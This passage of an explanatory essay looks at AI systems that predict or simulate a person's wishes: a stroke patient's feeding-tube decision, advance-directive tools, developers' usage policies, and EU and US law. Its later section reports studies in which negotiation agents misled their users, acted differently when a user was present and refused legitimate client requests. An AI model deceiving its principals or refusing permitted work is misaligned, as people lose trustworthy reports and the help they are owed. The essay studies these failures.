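Ruth then answers 40 questions about treatments. The program receives 20 of the answers and predicts the other 20. It gets 16 right, while a version given only her demographics gets 14. A month later, Ruth answers those 20 questions again and gives the same answer to 17. The difference between 16 and 14 proves little, but three of the program's four mistakes concern feeding tubes, which it predicted she would refuse every time. She corrects it by writing that she would accept a tube for a few weeks if she might learn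 to swallow again, but not permanently.

A year later she has the stroke. The doctors ask her children to write down separately what they think she would want. Her son writes that she would refuse the tube, and her daughter writes that she isn't sure. They open the program's report only after writing their answers. It begins with Ruth's note and its date, then the email about May. It estimates that she would accept a short trial, but gives "not enough evidence" for exactly how long.

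The doctors think Ruth has a fair chance of swallowing again. Everyone agrees to try the feeding tube for three weeks and then reconsider. The hospital files the report, the initial views and the decision. If Ruth recovers, someone will ask her whether they made the right decision.

The son's guess matched the simulation's original prediction, but Ruth's own note showed that both were wrong. A simple search would have found the note.

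### Stating wishes or predicting them

Ruth might have spent two afternoons setting up the simulation, time she could have used to write an advance directive. Funer and Hempeler don't oppose predictors, but they want at least as much effort to go into helping people state their wishes. They give a directive more moral weight than a prediction. They also argue, crediting Mertes, that making a P4 accurate enough may take more work than getting more people to complete directives.

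Existing digital tools address several of the reasons people don't write advance directives. The website PREPARE for Your Care guides users through their values, helps them talk to relatives and doctors, and produces a document. The DiAD app simulates future health states so that people can react to something more concrete than a form. Electronic registries help hospitals find directives, and medical-records software can prompt a doctor to raise the subject when a patient reaches a certain age or receives a certain diagnosis. Language models could explain treatments in simpler words or point out that two of someone's instructions conflict.

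One review of web-based planning programmes found that users were satisfied, learned more, communicated better and recorded more of their wishes, but another found American planning apps "limited in both quality and scope". Funer and Hempeler concede that many planning schemes have suffered from low uptake, shallow reflection and poor timing. An increase in completed forms is also not evidence that patients got the treatment they wanted. AI tools may also steer people towards particular choices or invent medical facts.

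The case for stated wishes is therefore stronger in principle than in measured results. Still, it seems right to put effort into planning tools first, because people can read, correct or refuse to sign the document a mediocre tool produces, while an unconscious patient can't review or reject a mediocre prediction.

The two approaches also work together. A prediction can prompt someone to think, as the wrong answers about feeding tubes did for Ruth, as long as the person doesn't simply approve whatever the program drafts. Psychiatry may be a good place to try this. Funer and Hempeler cite reviews in which 40 to 45 per cent of psychiatric inpatients lacked the capacity to decide about treatment. Many regain that capacity, so they could state their wishes between episodes and later judge whether a proxy had followed those wishes.

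### When someone tells a general model to be Ruth

In the original case, Ruth's son had only a general model and her record. Suppose he tells the model to answer as Ruth and give a final decision, which her doctors will follow. If the model refuses to discuss the matter, he learns nothing and may try another program. If it obeys, it replies "No tube, thank you" as though it were Ruth.

A better reply would explain that the model has no authority to decide for her. It would then go through the emails for anything relevant, say how little they settle, and suggest that he ring her sister. If he still wants a guess, the model can give one in the third person and say how uncertain it is. Priya has a better reason to ask for a performance, because she wants to rehearse her garden-centre proposal. A model can play Martin for her as long as neither of them treats its reaction as his decision.

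The developers' published rules support parts of this approach. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban automating high-stakes decisions in medicine, law, finance and other areas without human review, but don't specify who should review a decision or how. A separate rule bans building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Earlier wording of this rule, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, covered providing such advice generally. The article describes terms like these as a way for developers to shift liability to users.

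Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, is more detailed. It requires a qualified person with authority to change a high-risk recommendation to review it before anyone relies or acts on it. Whoever uses the model must also make sure the person affected knows AI was involved. High-risk areas include starting or stopping a treatment, advising on a specific legal matter, and recommending how to divide savings among particular investments. Research and summaries that stop short of a recommendation are exempt, so a search of Ruth's emails would probably be too. In an earlier update, Anthropic had limited such requirements to output that reached consumers.

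These requirements don't fit a simulated patient well. The reviewer must have training or experience in the relevant field, but the doctors who understand feeding tubes don't know Ruth, and her son, who does, doesn't understand feeding tubes. Ruth is also unconscious, so nobody can tell her that AI was involved. Neither company's policy covers proxies for people who can't decide for themselves, or requires a test of whether a simulation matches the person. Anthropic doesn't list corporate strategy as a high-risk area, so its policy doesn't require a qualified reviewer for Priya's rehearsal.

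Both companies ban deceptive impersonation. OpenAI also bans using a person's voice or photorealistic image without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Neither rule clearly covers a text simulation that everyone knows is artificial. But OpenAI's privacy rules prohibit profiling people's private information without their authorisation, and they list no exception for relatives acting out of concern.

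Usage policies govern the people who use a model, while other documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how the model itself should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 version states that models should use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should also strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves and be truthful about what they don't know.

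These principles don't specify whose intent matters when a son asks about his mother. He is the user, and she is only a person affected. If the model follows his literal instruction, it gives a decision in her voice, but if it considers his goal of doing what she would want, it tells him that her emails don't settle the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in substance to the old one and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers. Such examples give little guidance on difficult cases like this one.

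Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, encourages frank, personal help with medical, legal and financial questions. It treats role-play as a performance, so a model isn't lying when it speaks as a character and both sides understand that it is doing so. It also expects the model to express no more confidence than it has. Ruth's son may begin with role-play, but once he sincerely asks what his mother wants, the answer has to meet the standard for sincere statements. The constitution also gives priority to human oversight, but by this it means people's ability to correct AI systems, not a doctor's review of a recommendation. It has no specific rule for simulated patients or for verdicts that other people will treat as binding.

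### What the law asks of the human

Under the European Union's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. High-risk systems include credit scoring and AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. It isn't clear whether a program that predicts a patient's wishes would count as such a device.

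EU data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they seriously affect someone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can be such a decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, if a hospital always followed its simulation, its decisions might count as automated even if a doctor signed them. An automated decision that uses health data requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Ruth never consented, so a decision of this kind about her would require a substantial public interest.

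In the United States, some medical advice software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it serves health professionals who can check its reasoning themselves. A fine-tuned model that can't show why it predicts a refusal would be unlikely to meet that condition. Software that advises families doesn't qualify for this exemption.

Financial rules focus more on who is responsible. An EU firm must find out how much risk a client will tolerate and how large a loss the client can bear, whether a person or a program gives the advice. American brokers must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. Neither system requires a person to approve every automated recommendation, so Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point. Nadia's adviser would not have broken any rule merely by using software.

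### Agents that report back to their users

A human reviewer also needs an honest account of what the program has done. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent worked from a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult the user, who was played by another model. The user had to approve the final deal but couldn't see the agent's conversation with the other side.

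Agents with an active user obtained 13.7 per cent more on average. When the user took part only in an opening consultation, the gain was 7.0 per cent. A user who answered every query with something like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

But in 14.3 per cent of negotiations with an active user, the agent misled that user, usually by misreporting an offer or leaving out an important alternative. The rate was 50.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents without a user present have no user to mislead, so it is fairer to compare how agents treated the other side. The share that made false claims about the negotiation, invented urgency or added terms outside the agreed scope rose from 2.6 per cent without an active user to 5.5 per cent with one. The share of negotiations in which agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand rose from 2.9 to 17.4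 per cent.

If someone like Leah, the injured worker, sends an agent to negotiate her settlement, it might tell her that the company won't raise its offer when the company never said so. She couldn't detect this from the sum she received, because the misconduct was unrelated to the payout. She and anyone reviewing the agent's work would need the full transcript. Real clients may also behave differently from simulated ones.

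### Instructions and training for loyalty

Li and Shi tried to make agents more loyal by giving them seven written rules based on more than 50 failed conversations. With the rules, Claude Sonnet failed 19.4 per cent of the time. Agents that leaked less also refused more of their clients' legitimate requests, and neither the rules nor the additional training they tried removed this trade-off.

Huang and colleagues had better results with a different kind of training. After each reply, a second model tried to work out the client's secrets from it. The training program rewarded the agent for progress on the task and subtracted half of its leakage score, calculated as

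leakage = Σ(w × s) ÷ Σw,

where w is the importance of a secret, from 1 to 3, and s is how much of it the second model recovered, from 0 to 1. If an agent gives away a client's budget (w = 3) but keeps her deadline secret (w = 1), its leakage is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent.

| Model | Leakage without loyalty instructions | With loyalty instructions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% |
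| Marin 8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 16.3% | not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 12.5% | not trained |

Training helped all three models without making them lie noticeably more, while instructions helped one small model a lot and the others little or not at all. On Li and Shi's test, training cut the Qwen model's failure rate from 41.7 to 12.0 per cent. The trained model refused far fewer legitimate requests and leaked slightly less, so the trade-off between answering legitimate requests and preventing leaks isn't fixed, at least for a small model that begins with many needless refusals.

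Agents must also resist manipulation. GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations in response to fake endorsements and false urgency, even though it had information about how much ready cash the user needed. Training raised the Marin model's share of correct decisions in such cases from 51.6 to 80.5 per cent, still below the 87.9 per cent that Claude Opus 4.8 scored without that training.

In all of these tests, the agent could learn what its client wanted from a briefing or by asking. A simulation built from Nadia's emails has to infer what she wants, and hers inferred that she wanted 80 per cent of her savings in stocks when she wanted 40. Loyalty training might help it defend its figure against a pushy salesman, but the figure would still be wrong.
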